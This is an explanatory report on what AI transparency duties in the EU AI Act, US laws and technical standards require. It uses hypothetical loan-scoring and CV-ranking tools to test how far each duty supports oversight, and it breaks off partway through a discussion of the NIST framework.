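# What AI transparency laws require: explanation, disclosure, provenance, documentation and audit

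## What transparency can mean, and how to tell whether a duty helps oversight

In artificial intelligence (AI) law and policy, transparency is a general term for making information about AI systems available to people who did not build them. Legislators became interested in it as banks, employers and schools began using AI in decisions about people. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn millions or billions of numerical settings from data. Even their developers cannot read those settings as a chain of reasons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a number of US state and city laws and several technical standards all contain duties or recommendations labelled as transparency.

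These duties have little in common. One law may oblige a bank to give reasons for refusing a loan, while another may require only a line on a website. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, call transparency a "suitcase word", a term with so many meanings that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other. Five of those meanings cover nearly everything the laws require. They differ in how much they help with oversight, which here means that an identified party (a customer, an auditor, a regulator) can detect a problem with a system, verify it and act on it.

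### Five meanings and one loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's income, debts, address and repayment history to produce a score from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below 60. Nobody has noticed that the model gives people from certain districts lower scores than their repayment records justify. Most residents of those districts belong to an ethnic minority.

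| Meaning | Definition | What it would produce for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of why a system produced an output, or of how it produces outputs in general, in a form that someone can understand | A letter telling a refused applicant that her debts were too high for her income, and that she would have passed with €3,000 less debt |
| Disclosure | A statement of fact to a person or the public | A line on the application form: "We use AI to assess applications" |
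| Provenance | Information about where a piece of content came from, including whether AI made or altered it | A mark in the file of the refusal letter, showing that a language model wrote the text |
| Documentation | Technical records about a system's design, data, testing and operation, for regulators or business customers | The software company's file on the past loans it used for training and on the model's error rates, with a log of every score |
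| Auditability | The condition in which someone other than the developer or user can test a system or check claims about it | Access for an outside tester, who can score invented applicants or study past decisions |

The letter to the applicant can be accurate, since less debt would have got her the loan, and still hide the fault. The penalty on her district shows up only when someone compares many applicants, and she has only her own letter. The letter can also be wrong. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds tools for explaining outputs. Many of these tools are "post-hoc", meaning they infer an explanation after the decision instead of reading it from the model's workings. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, warn that such explanations may distort the real causes, and that different tools can explain the same data very differently.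 They also distinguish an explanation from a justification, which tells people why a decision is a good one without describing how the system reached it. "We lend responsibly, and your debts exceed our guidelines" is a justification, and the bank could send it whatever the model had done.

The line on the application form requires almost nothing of the bank, and it is equally true whether the model is sound or faulty. It doesn't tell the applicant why she was refused or how to test those reasons. A bank could also explain every refusal carefully without ever mentioning that software had produced the score.

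Provenance fits this example awkwardly because a credit score is a number in the bank's own database, and nobody needs a watermark (a signal hidden in content that software can detect) to find out where it came from. Provenance does matter for the refusal letter, or for a photograph of a payslip that the applicant uploads and that an image generator could have forged. But even a flawless watermark on the letter would not make the decision behind it any clearer.

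Documentation can be complete without leading to any oversight. The software company's file might contain a table of error rates by district that would reveal the fault, but the applicant has no access to the file, the bank may never open it, and a regulator would need to know it exists to ask for it.

An outside tester, by contrast, could expose the penalty without any account of how the model works, by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their address. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards set beforehand, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. One of its examples is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The reporters had no access to the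 formula, but they compared its scores with what defendants later did and found racial bias, a finding that the program's maker disputed.

Auditability can fail as a safeguard because it only makes an audit possible, and a bank can open its systems to testers without any coming. It is also not fully separate from the other duties. Verma and colleagues count records, logs and explanations among the things that make an audit easier. A tester who has none of them may be able to prove that the district penalty exists but not whether it came from the training data or from a design choice.

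### How one word came to cover them

Much of the European usage goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. Transparency is one of the seven requirements in the guidelines. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a commentary from an EU-funded research project, explains that the group divided this requirement into traceability, explainability and communication, which correspond roughly to documentation, explanation and disclosure in the table above. The group interpreted all three broadly. The commentary quotes the requirement as extending to "the data, the system and the business models", so a bank would also have to explain why it uses a scoring model at all. Under communication, the group wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental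 rights require it.

The group placed auditability under accountability, a separate requirement from transparency, and described it as the means of assessing algorithms, data and design processes. Later writers often do not distinguish auditability from transparency.

The EU AI Act adopted the scheme in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a preamble that explain a law's purpose but are not binding. *Recital 27* repeats the seven principles and defines transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". The definition also covers making people aware that they are interacting with AI, informing the organisations that use a system of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. It no longer mentions the business model. It also doesn't mention marking AI-made content, although Article 50, a binding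 article of the same Act, makes this form of provenance a transparency duty.

Computer scientists use "transparency" in yet another sense, as a property of an algorithm equivalent to interpretability. A model is transparent in this sense if it is simple enough for a skilled person to follow. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast this with the law, where transparency is a means to other ends, above all accountability. Accountability requires that people can work out who is to blame when a system's output is wrong, and this may take quite different information from what gives them good reason to trust the output. In the loan case, an engineer might supply a chart of the factors that moved the score, but a court would want to know who chose the training data and who approved the tests.

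In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) criticized the draft AI Act. They argued that its drafters had recast transparency as explanation, which lets the provider decide what outsiders see, and that its secrecy requirements stifle accountability in practice. They wanted a return to disclosure but conceded that disclosure alone would not be enough.

### What the catalogues found

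Several researchers have tried to list the meanings of transparency systematically. The survey by Mei and colleagues predates the AI Act and most of the US laws, so its value now is mainly historical. It sorts the research into work on data, systems and outputs, and gives seven definitions from seven fields, including public policy, data collection, reproducibility and fairness. Six describe disclosure, and the other, from interpretability research, describes explanation. None requires that an outsider be able to check the information, although the reproducibility definition comes close because it requires enough detail to reproduce a system's performance. The survey does not cover marks on AI-made content.

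The same survey lists deception and information overload among the means for transparency, which a legislator might not expect. A company can publish statements that mislead, deliberately or not. It can also overwhelm people with true statements they cannot use, such as a model's technical settings instead of information they could understand. Both would count as transparency under a loosely worded duty.

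In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the 2019 guidelines, the AI Act and several technical standards, against 24 criteria. The criteria included whether a document relates transparency to training data and whether it names regulators as an audience. At least two of the researchers read each document, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They found that no two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency and that three lacked a clear definition of the word.

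Genovesi and colleagues' results on who should receive information are the most relevant to oversight. All seven documents name users, four clearly name testing and auditing organisations, and only two, including the AI Act, clearly name regulators. The most widely named recipients are therefore the people who can do least with technical information. Genovesi and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study with room for interpretation, and a different choice of documents could well change the counts. The pattern is still a reason to look first at who receives the information.

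### Four questions to ask of a duty

A name tells us little, then, about whether a duty helps anyone oversee an AI system. Four questions do better, and each of the laws and standards in the sections that follow has to answer them:

1. Who receives the information?
2. How exactly does the text specify its content?
3. Can anyone check it?
4. What can the recipient do with it?

These questions draw heavily on disclosure policy research that predates the current AI laws. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied public disclosure schemes such as nutrition labels and the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants post in their windows. They concluded that such a scheme works only as a cycle in which people notice the information, understand it and let it change their choices, and companies then notice the changed choices and respond. Hygiene grades work well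 because diners see a single letter when deciding where to eat, and owners notice when they lose customers. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency as an ideal for algorithms. Among them are that looking inside a system is different from understanding it, and that information achieves little when the people who hold it have no power to act.

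Giving information only to a regulator can help oversight more than publishing it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, examines "qualified transparency", in which oversight bodies receive information that stays confidential to everyone else. If the software company in the loan example had to publish its test results, it would probably publish a thin summary to protect its trade secrets. A regulator bound to secrecy could demand the whole file, including the table by district.

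A law needs to specify exactly what companies must disclose because they tailor their disclosures to its wording. If it requires "meaningful information" about the scoring model, the bank can comply with almost any paragraph that mentions income and debt. If it requires the refusal rate for each district over the past twelve months, the bank has to produce a table that shows the fault. Mei and colleagues observe that vague phrases like "meaningful information" have left lawyers and engineers guessing at what transparency means.

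Checking matters because the party that supplies the information usually has an interest in what people conclude from it. According to the same survey, an organisation that uses an AI system aims, among other things, to lead people "into some action or behavior", while those people want to find out whether the system deserves trust. An explanation can serve the first aim while defeating the second. A company's own audit does not solve this problem. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

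Legislators most easily forget the fourth question, about use. A refused applicant who learns that the bank has recorded a debt she paid off years ago can have the record corrected. If she learns only that "a range of factors" counted against her, all she can do is try another bank. Gyevnar and colleagues credit the scholar Bayamlıoğlu with the legal argument that people should judge transparency by how far it helps someone contest a decision. The fourth question extends that idea to regulators, who can order changes, and to journalists, who can embarrass a bank.

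Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because a very poor answer to one question can cancel good answers to the other three. For example, precise and verified figures don't change the district penalty if the person who receives them has no power to act.

### What a critic would object

Mei and colleagues instead want users to be able to decide for themselves whether to trust a system. This requires information that is honest, understandable to its audience, and relevant to what users see in their own dealings with the system. On that view, the line on the application form has some worth even if the applicant can do nothing with it, because by including it the bank treats her as someone entitled to know how it is dealing with her. The line scores low on the four questions, and the objection to that seems right as far as it goes. Oversight is one of several purposes of transparency,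 and a low score is no reason to repeal a duty that serves another purpose well.

A more political objection is that the yardstick favours experts. *Blind transparency*, a critical reading of the AI Act, contends that the Act's concept of transparency gives priority to experts and AI providers, hinders wider public participation and obscures conflicts between values. The yardstick's four questions are open to the same charge because they reward access for auditors and regulators. An auditor can establish that the model marks down certain districts, but no audit can settle whether it is fair to let a bank use addresses at all, because every audit needs a standard that somebody else has chosen. The only good reply is that the yardstick leaves open who the overseers are, so a residents' association with access to refusal rates would count as much as a government inspector.

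Duties are also hard to judge one at a time. Records that nobody reads have little value alone, but an audit may be impossible without them, so each duty has to be considered alongside what else the same law provides. The questions also don't capture some effects, such as when a company that has to record its error rates reduces them before anyone looks. They don't cover the drawbacks of disclosure either. Details of how a system works can help people attack it, and an applicant who knew how the bank weighs each item could make her application look stronger than it is.

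### The AI Act in outline

Several of the cases ahead come from the AI Act, which distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses one. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model would be both.

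The Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety part of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which puts loan scoring in the second group. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers because, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The large language models behind chatbots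 are an example. Article 50 covers telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking AI-made content, whether or not the system is high-risk.

Many high-risk systems reach the market without an outside assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU member states designate to assess systems. The maker of the loan model would assess its own compliance. Verma and colleagues give a different impression when they describe notified bodies as evaluating systems for hiring, education and government services before deployment.

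The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties applying in stages. Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Setting up the authorities was still a problem in the summer, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five member states that had given the Commission final notice of their contact points for the Act, and three more that were awaiting national decisions. The calendar below combines *Article 113* of the Act, as amended, with the transitional rules.

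| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented |
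| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including loan scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The exception in the last row matters more than the postponement. Outside the public sector, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the date they start to apply to it only if the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. The European Union treats all copies of the same type and model as one system for this purpose, so one lawful sale before that date exempts every later copy. If the software company sells its scoring model to a single bank before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the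 model to other banks, including the district penalty, without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

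## The EU rule that high-risk systems be "sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 is the only one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with the word "transparency" in its title, and it requires transparency only towards deployers. Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Because the tool was trained on past hiring decisions at several large firms, it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, many of them women who took time out to raise children. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and Article 13 will apply to new tools of this kind from 2 December 2027.

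### What Article 13 requires

Paragraph 1 requires a provider to design and develop the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also ties the "type and degree" of transparency to the provider's and deployer's other duties, which makes this general requirement more specific. Under Article 26, for example, an employer using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor how it works. If the employer cannot do this with what the provider has supplied, the system is not transparent enough.

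Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use with information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, but the entries for the CV tool are hypothetical.

| Contents of the instructions | Condition | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | None | The software company's name and address |
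| Intended purpose | None | Ranking applicants for office jobs |
| Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None | How often the ranking agrees with experienced recruiters, and that it does worse on translated CVs |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None | A warning that employment gaps lower the score |
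| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" | A list of the CV entries that moved the score, if the tool can produce one |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" | Accuracy for women and for men |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training and test data | "When appropriate" | Which firms' hiring decisions the tool learned from |
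| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "Where applicable" | That a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well |
| Changes the provider has planned in advance | "If any" | A yearly retraining |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting the output | None | A screen on which recruiters can overrule the ranking |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | An update schedule |
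| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" | Where the tool saves its record of each ranking |

The conditions apply to the items that would best expose the fault. The Commission's 2021 draft required performance figures for groups outright, and the legislators later added "when appropriate". Such figures seem appropriate for any hiring tool, and a regulator could well insist on them. But a provider that published a single accuracy figure for everyone could now argue that group figures were not appropriate for its tool, which the 2021 wording did not allow.

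The unconditional duty to warn about risks to fundamental rights makes up for some of this. If the provider knows that employment gaps lower the score, it has to tell the employer. The provider cannot safely avoid finding out, because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias.

### Manual, explanation tool or interpretable model

The article leaves open whether a provider must build an interpretable model, supply a tool that explains each output, or only write a good manual.

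The case for the manual rests on the wording. The general test is whether deployers can *interpret* an output, while *explain* appears only in an item that providers must supply "where applicable". The two words plausibly mean different things. A recruiter can interpret a score of 70 if she knows what it measures, how reliable it is and when to distrust it. She needs an explanation only to find out why this applicant got 70 and not 80. "Where applicable" also suggests that the legislators expected some lawful high-risk systems to have no means of explaining their outputs.

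However, paragraph 1 concerns the design of the system, and a separate paragraph covers the manual. If a manual were always enough, paragraph 1 would add nothing. Article 14, on human oversight, supports this reading because it refers to "interpretation tools" that help the people in charge read the output correctly. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the general test and to the items on explaining and interpreting output. It presents these techniques as practices that can help providers comply, but does not call them compulsory.

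Few would argue that the article requires an interpretable model. Such a requirement would shut most neural networks out of hiring, lending and every other high-risk use. Legislators who intended that would surely have said so, and "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency would be an odd way to word a ban. There is still a serious argument for the stricter reading. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a tool which explains a complex model after the fact can't be perfectly faithful to it, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. On the strict reading, a recruiter who relies on an unfaithful explanation is misinterpreting the output, so only a model she can follow directly is sufficiently transparent.

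The most defensible reading of Article 13 is that providers must make the system's output understandable to deployers, though no court has ruled on the point. Every provider must supply a manual, and on this reading, a provider whose deployers would still misread the output must also build something more. For the CV tool, that probably means an explanation tool, since a recruiter who sees only a number has no sensible way to decide when to overrule it.

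### The records behind the manual

Most of what an investigator would want comes from articles without "transparency" in their titles. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes Annex IV, which lists the minimum contents. These include the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned it. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, the metrics for potentially discriminatory effects, and the system's accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends it to be used. All of Annex IV applies only "as applicable" to the system, but the item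 on groups has no additional "when appropriate" qualifier. The regulator's file is therefore more likely than the employer's manual to contain the figures for women.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, shows that small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" can now supply less detail, using a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. The Commission still has to design the form, which will determine how much of the information in Annex IV these companies must provide.

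Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and help the provider and deployer monitor the system, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. A CV-screening tool that logged only when it ran and whether it crashed might comply. To be useful in a discrimination case, it would have to log each applicant's score and the model version that produced it.

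Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires providers to keep documents available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after a year may therefore find that the record of her score has been deleted, even though the test reports still exist.

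Registration is the only duty in this group that gives information to the public. Article 49 requires providers of Annex III systems to register themselves and their systems in a database that the Commission must run under Article 71. Each entry includes the system's intended purpose, a brief description of its data and operating logic and, for most systems, the instructions for use that Article 13 requires for deployers, which anyone could then read. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 49* lists the exceptions. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Deployers register only if they are public bodies or act for one, so the database would include a city council that used the CV tool but not a supermarket chain that did.

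Some providers conclude that their Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Earlier drafts of the Omnibus would have freed these providers from registering. According to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, the final deal kept the duty to register but reduced the information they must submit. One of the two items deleted from the 2024 text from the Council of the EU was a short summary of why the provider considers its system not high-risk. The public will see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it fits. The CV tool could not use the exemption, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

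It is unclear when registration begins. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty, Article 49, is in the fifth. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* concludes that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. However, the journalist Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. A provider could also argue that it does not have to register yet, because Article 49 applies to high-risk systems and the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. This argument makes little practical difference while there is no database to register in.

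### Who would find the fault in the CV tool

Once all these duties apply, four parties would receive quite different things.

| Recipient | What they receive | Chance of finding the penalty for employment gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The manual, and the logs it controls | Good if the provider found the penalty and reported it; otherwise the employer has to compare its own applicants' scores |
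| Applicant | A notice that the employer uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about her; in some cases an explanation under Article 86 | Poor, because she sees only her own case |
| Regulator | On request, the Annex IV file and the logs, with further powers to reach data and source code | Good, once it has a reason to ask |
| Public | The database entry, including the manual | Only if the manual mentions it; the entry does not show which private employers use the tool |

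The employer is the only recipient that gets detailed information without asking and also has to act on it. Article 26 requires it to follow the manual. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But it has mixed motives for looking for faults. It bought the tool to save recruiters' time, and looking for a fault could mean giving up that saving and inviting claims from applicants it has already rejected. But those claims could be expensive if somebody else finds the fault first.

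An employer can also become a provider. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) contrasts a recruiter who has Microsoft's Copilot summarise CVs, and then judges the candidates herself, with a team that uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists them. In the second case, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to give its own recruiters the Article 13 manual. The maker of the underlying tool would have to help with documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of sale might be enough.

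### The charge that explanation protects secrecy

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argued against the 2021 draft by contrasting two ideas of transparency. In what they call the logic of disclosure, outsiders see the original records and draw their own conclusions. (This narrower sense of "disclosure" excludes a statement of fact such as "we use AI".) In the logic of communication, whoever holds the records prepares an account of them. Their example of communication is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it.

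They treat explainable AI as a form of communication. The provider typically builds a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and the factors this second model identifies can depend on the developer as well as the technique. The provider of the CV tool could choose a method that produces the explanation "limited recent experience" and omits the gap. Because the draft left most providers to assess their own compliance, they would also decide what counted as "sufficiently transparent". They could keep the model itself a trade secret and offer an explanation in its place.

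They also argue that enforcement would depend on providers reporting problems, because the draft gave affected people no way to complain and had deployers report malfunctions to the provider. They add that even a regulator that obtained the training data or source code would have to keep what it found confidential, so journalists and campaigners could not act on it.

The final Act addresses much of the argument about enforcement, though it keeps the confidentiality rules. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Deployers must report risks and serious incidents to authorities as well as to the provider. Public bodies must register their use of most Annex III systems and assess the effects on fundamental rights. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation.

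Their argument about Article 13 is still as strong as when they made it. The general test is almost word for word the one they criticised, with "deployers" in place of "users". The legislators added items on explaining and interpreting output, but these call for more communication from the provider, which is what Busuioc and colleagues had objected to. No clause expressly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model. The word "correct" in paragraph 2 applies to the manual, and a manual can describe an explanation tool correctly even if the tool's explanations are poor.

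They overstate the contrast in one respect. They complain that a provider can meet the list in Article 13 "in an entirely black-box fashion", by giving statistics about outputs and nothing about the inner workings. But for the CV tool, an accurate table of scores for people with and without employment gaps would reveal more than the source code. The problem is instead that the provider calculates the table and Article 13 gives the employer no right to check it.

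Some of their evidence even supports the article. They cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about them and referred the auditors to the supplier. A compulsory manual for deployers directly addresses part of that problem.

### The defence of open wording

Defenders of Article 13 reply that its vagueness is deliberate, because the same sentence has to cover exam marking, credit scoring, border control and AI inside medical devices. A radiologist may need to see which part of a scan triggered an alert, while a bank needs error rates and a list of the data the model uses. A rule specific enough for one would be useless or harmful for the other. EU product law has long dealt with this by putting general requirements in the legislation and leaving the detail to technical standards, which are easier to revise. *Assessing High-Risk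 AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes many of the Act's provisions as inherently dependent on context.

Legislators have since accepted that one rule does not suit every product. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where Article 13 does not apply directly. It also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the requirements may be relaxed for other products because sector law already protects people at least as well.

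The defence is reasonable, but it depends on standards and guidelines supplying the detail. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (May 2026) noted that three of the planned harmonised standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were out in draft and that most were still in preparation. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. Until a standard or guideline covers Article 13 in detail, providers have to work out largely on their own what "sufficiently transparent" means. The variety of products also doesn't explain every gap. The Act could have required performance figures by group for all systems that evaluate people, without applying that requirement to medical scanners.

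### An attempt to turn the article into checks

Buscemi and colleagues, at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, tried to supply some of the missing detail. They broke the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks, drawing on international standards, an auditors' manual and scientific papers. The checks are either "tests", which measure how a system behaves, or "controls", which cover procedures or documents.

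Only two of the eight transparency checks are tests. One checks whether the system uses a recognised technique to give understandable explanations of individual outputs. The other checks whether visual tools highlight the relevant parts of the input, which suits images better than CVs. The remaining six checks are controls, which cover a standard description of the model, a data sheet for each dataset, notices that people are dealing with AI, statements of limitations, communication of risks, and plain language.

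The list is easier to use than the article itself, because an assessor could go through it in an afternoon and two assessors would probably agree on most of it. But the list assumes that Article 13 requires an explanation tool, which is disputed. It also describes transparency as serving users, regulators and auditors, while the article mentions only deployers. Neither test sets a pass mark or checks whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model works, so the CV tool could pass both with an explanation that never mentioned employment gaps. A separate fairness check, for metrics across protected groups, would be more likely to catch the fault.

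The group tried the checks on a system that Scania, the Swedish vehicle maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on its vehicles' internal networks. The engineers use SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, alongside logical rules that show why the system flagged an event. They also keep descriptions of the models and the data. The case shows that a company can organise its evidence this way, but the group did not measure how well anyone understood the explanations. The people reading them are also security engineers, who are about as well equipped to understand them as any deployer could be.

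A direct test of paragraph 1 would involve deployers, and none of the eight checks is such a test. An assessor could give recruiters the manual, any explanation tool and a set of CVs, some with errors planted in their scores, and count how many errors the recruiters caught.

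## How standards bodies define transparency

Article 13 of the AI Act leaves providers to work out what "sufficiently transparent" means. The obvious place to look is technical standards, documents in which a committee of experts agrees on terms, methods or requirements. ISO and the IEC, two international bodies with national members, jointly publish most of the standards on AI. The IEEE, an association of engineers, has a standard on transparency, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards that can carry legal weight under the Act.

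### What six documents mean by the word

| Document | Edition and status | Treatment of transparency | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022, international standard | "Appropriate information" about a system, available to "relevant stakeholders" | Vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | 2025, international and European standard | A catalogue of information about a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets | Topics |
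| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025, technical specification (a step below a full standard) | Covers explainability and interpretability | Methods to choose from |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023, international standard that companies can be certified against | No definition of its own; controls on documentation, logs and information for interested parties | A management process |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021, IEEE standard | "Honest" information relevant to the "causes" of a system's behaviour | Graded levels for five groups |
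| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 of January 2023, voluntary | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | Outcomes to aim for |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the four ISO/IEC documents in these editions.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate" or "relevant". According to a note, possible content includes performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. Both the bank's statement "We use AI to assess applications" and the software company's whole technical file could satisfy the definition. The standard defines explainability separately, as expressing the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. According to another note, explainability answers the question "Why?" without arguing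 that the result was the best one. Gyevnar and colleagues made the same distinction between an explanation and a justification.

ISO/IEC 12792 is much more specific about content. Its dataset entries would prompt the provider of the CV-ranking tool to describe the past hiring decisions in the training data. The catalogue helps identify what different audiences need, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply a given item. ISO/IEC TS 6254 similarly matches explanation methods to the purposes of different audiences. An engineer could use it to choose a technique, but not to find out how faithful an explanation has to be.

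To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks whether it has a working system for managing its AI, including a process for deciding what information to give to whom. The company selects the controls that apply to it and justifies any it leaves out. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the standard contains no procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act's specific requirements. The maker of the CV tool could hold a valid certificate even if its customers didn't know that the tool penalizes employment gaps.

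### IEEE 7001 and a hospital robot

IEEE 7001 is the only one of the six that grades transparency. (IEEE 7000, which Genovesi and colleagues included in their comparison, is a different standard that covers ethical concerns in the design of any kind of system.) Alan Winfield, who chaired the drafting group, and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The draft treats transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular stakeholder, in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. A system therefore has a separate level of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses in a dispute.

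The levels run from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The scale for users, as Winfield and colleagues set it out, works like this:

| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with example scenarios and the general principles of operation |
| 2 | Interactive training in which they can rehearse using the system |
| 3 | A way to ask "why did you just do that?" and get a brief, immediate answer |
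| 4 | A way to ask "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to their needs and situation |

The scale for accident investigators is about recording instead, because they arrive after the event and depend on whatever data the system kept.

Suppose a robot delivers medicines around a hospital. Its maker gives the nurses a good manual and nothing else, so they cannot ask the robot what it is about to do. This puts it at level 1 for users. It scores at or near the bottom for bystanders because no sign or signal tells visitors that it drives itself. But it scores high for investigators because it records what the sensors detected, what the robot decided and why, which would let the hospital reconstruct an accident second by second. A robot that could answer nurses' questions and alert visitors, but had no recorder, would score high for users and bystanders and low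 for investigators. Averaging each robot's scores would hide this difference.

This is the most useful idea in any of the six documents, because it makes the developer decide who should receive the information before deciding what to provide. It has two weaknesses as a rule for regulators. The standard lets whoever specifies or assesses the product choose the level, so a maker can honestly report a low one. The user scale also mostly records whether a function exists, so a robot with a "why did you just do that?" button could reach level 3 even if its answers were poor, although the definition requires honesty, which would exclude invented answers. Genovesi and colleagues describe a German specification, VDE SPEC 90012, that also sets no minimum level and only rates how far a product fulfils values such as transparency.

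### NIST's three questions

The NIST framework distinguishes transparency, which can show "what happened" in a system, from explainability, which can show "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which can show "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For NIST, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output given the system's purpose.

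For an applicant who scored 55 on the CV tool, the three answers might be:

- **What happened:** Version 3 of the tool scored her CV at 55 on 4 May and placed her 212th of 300.
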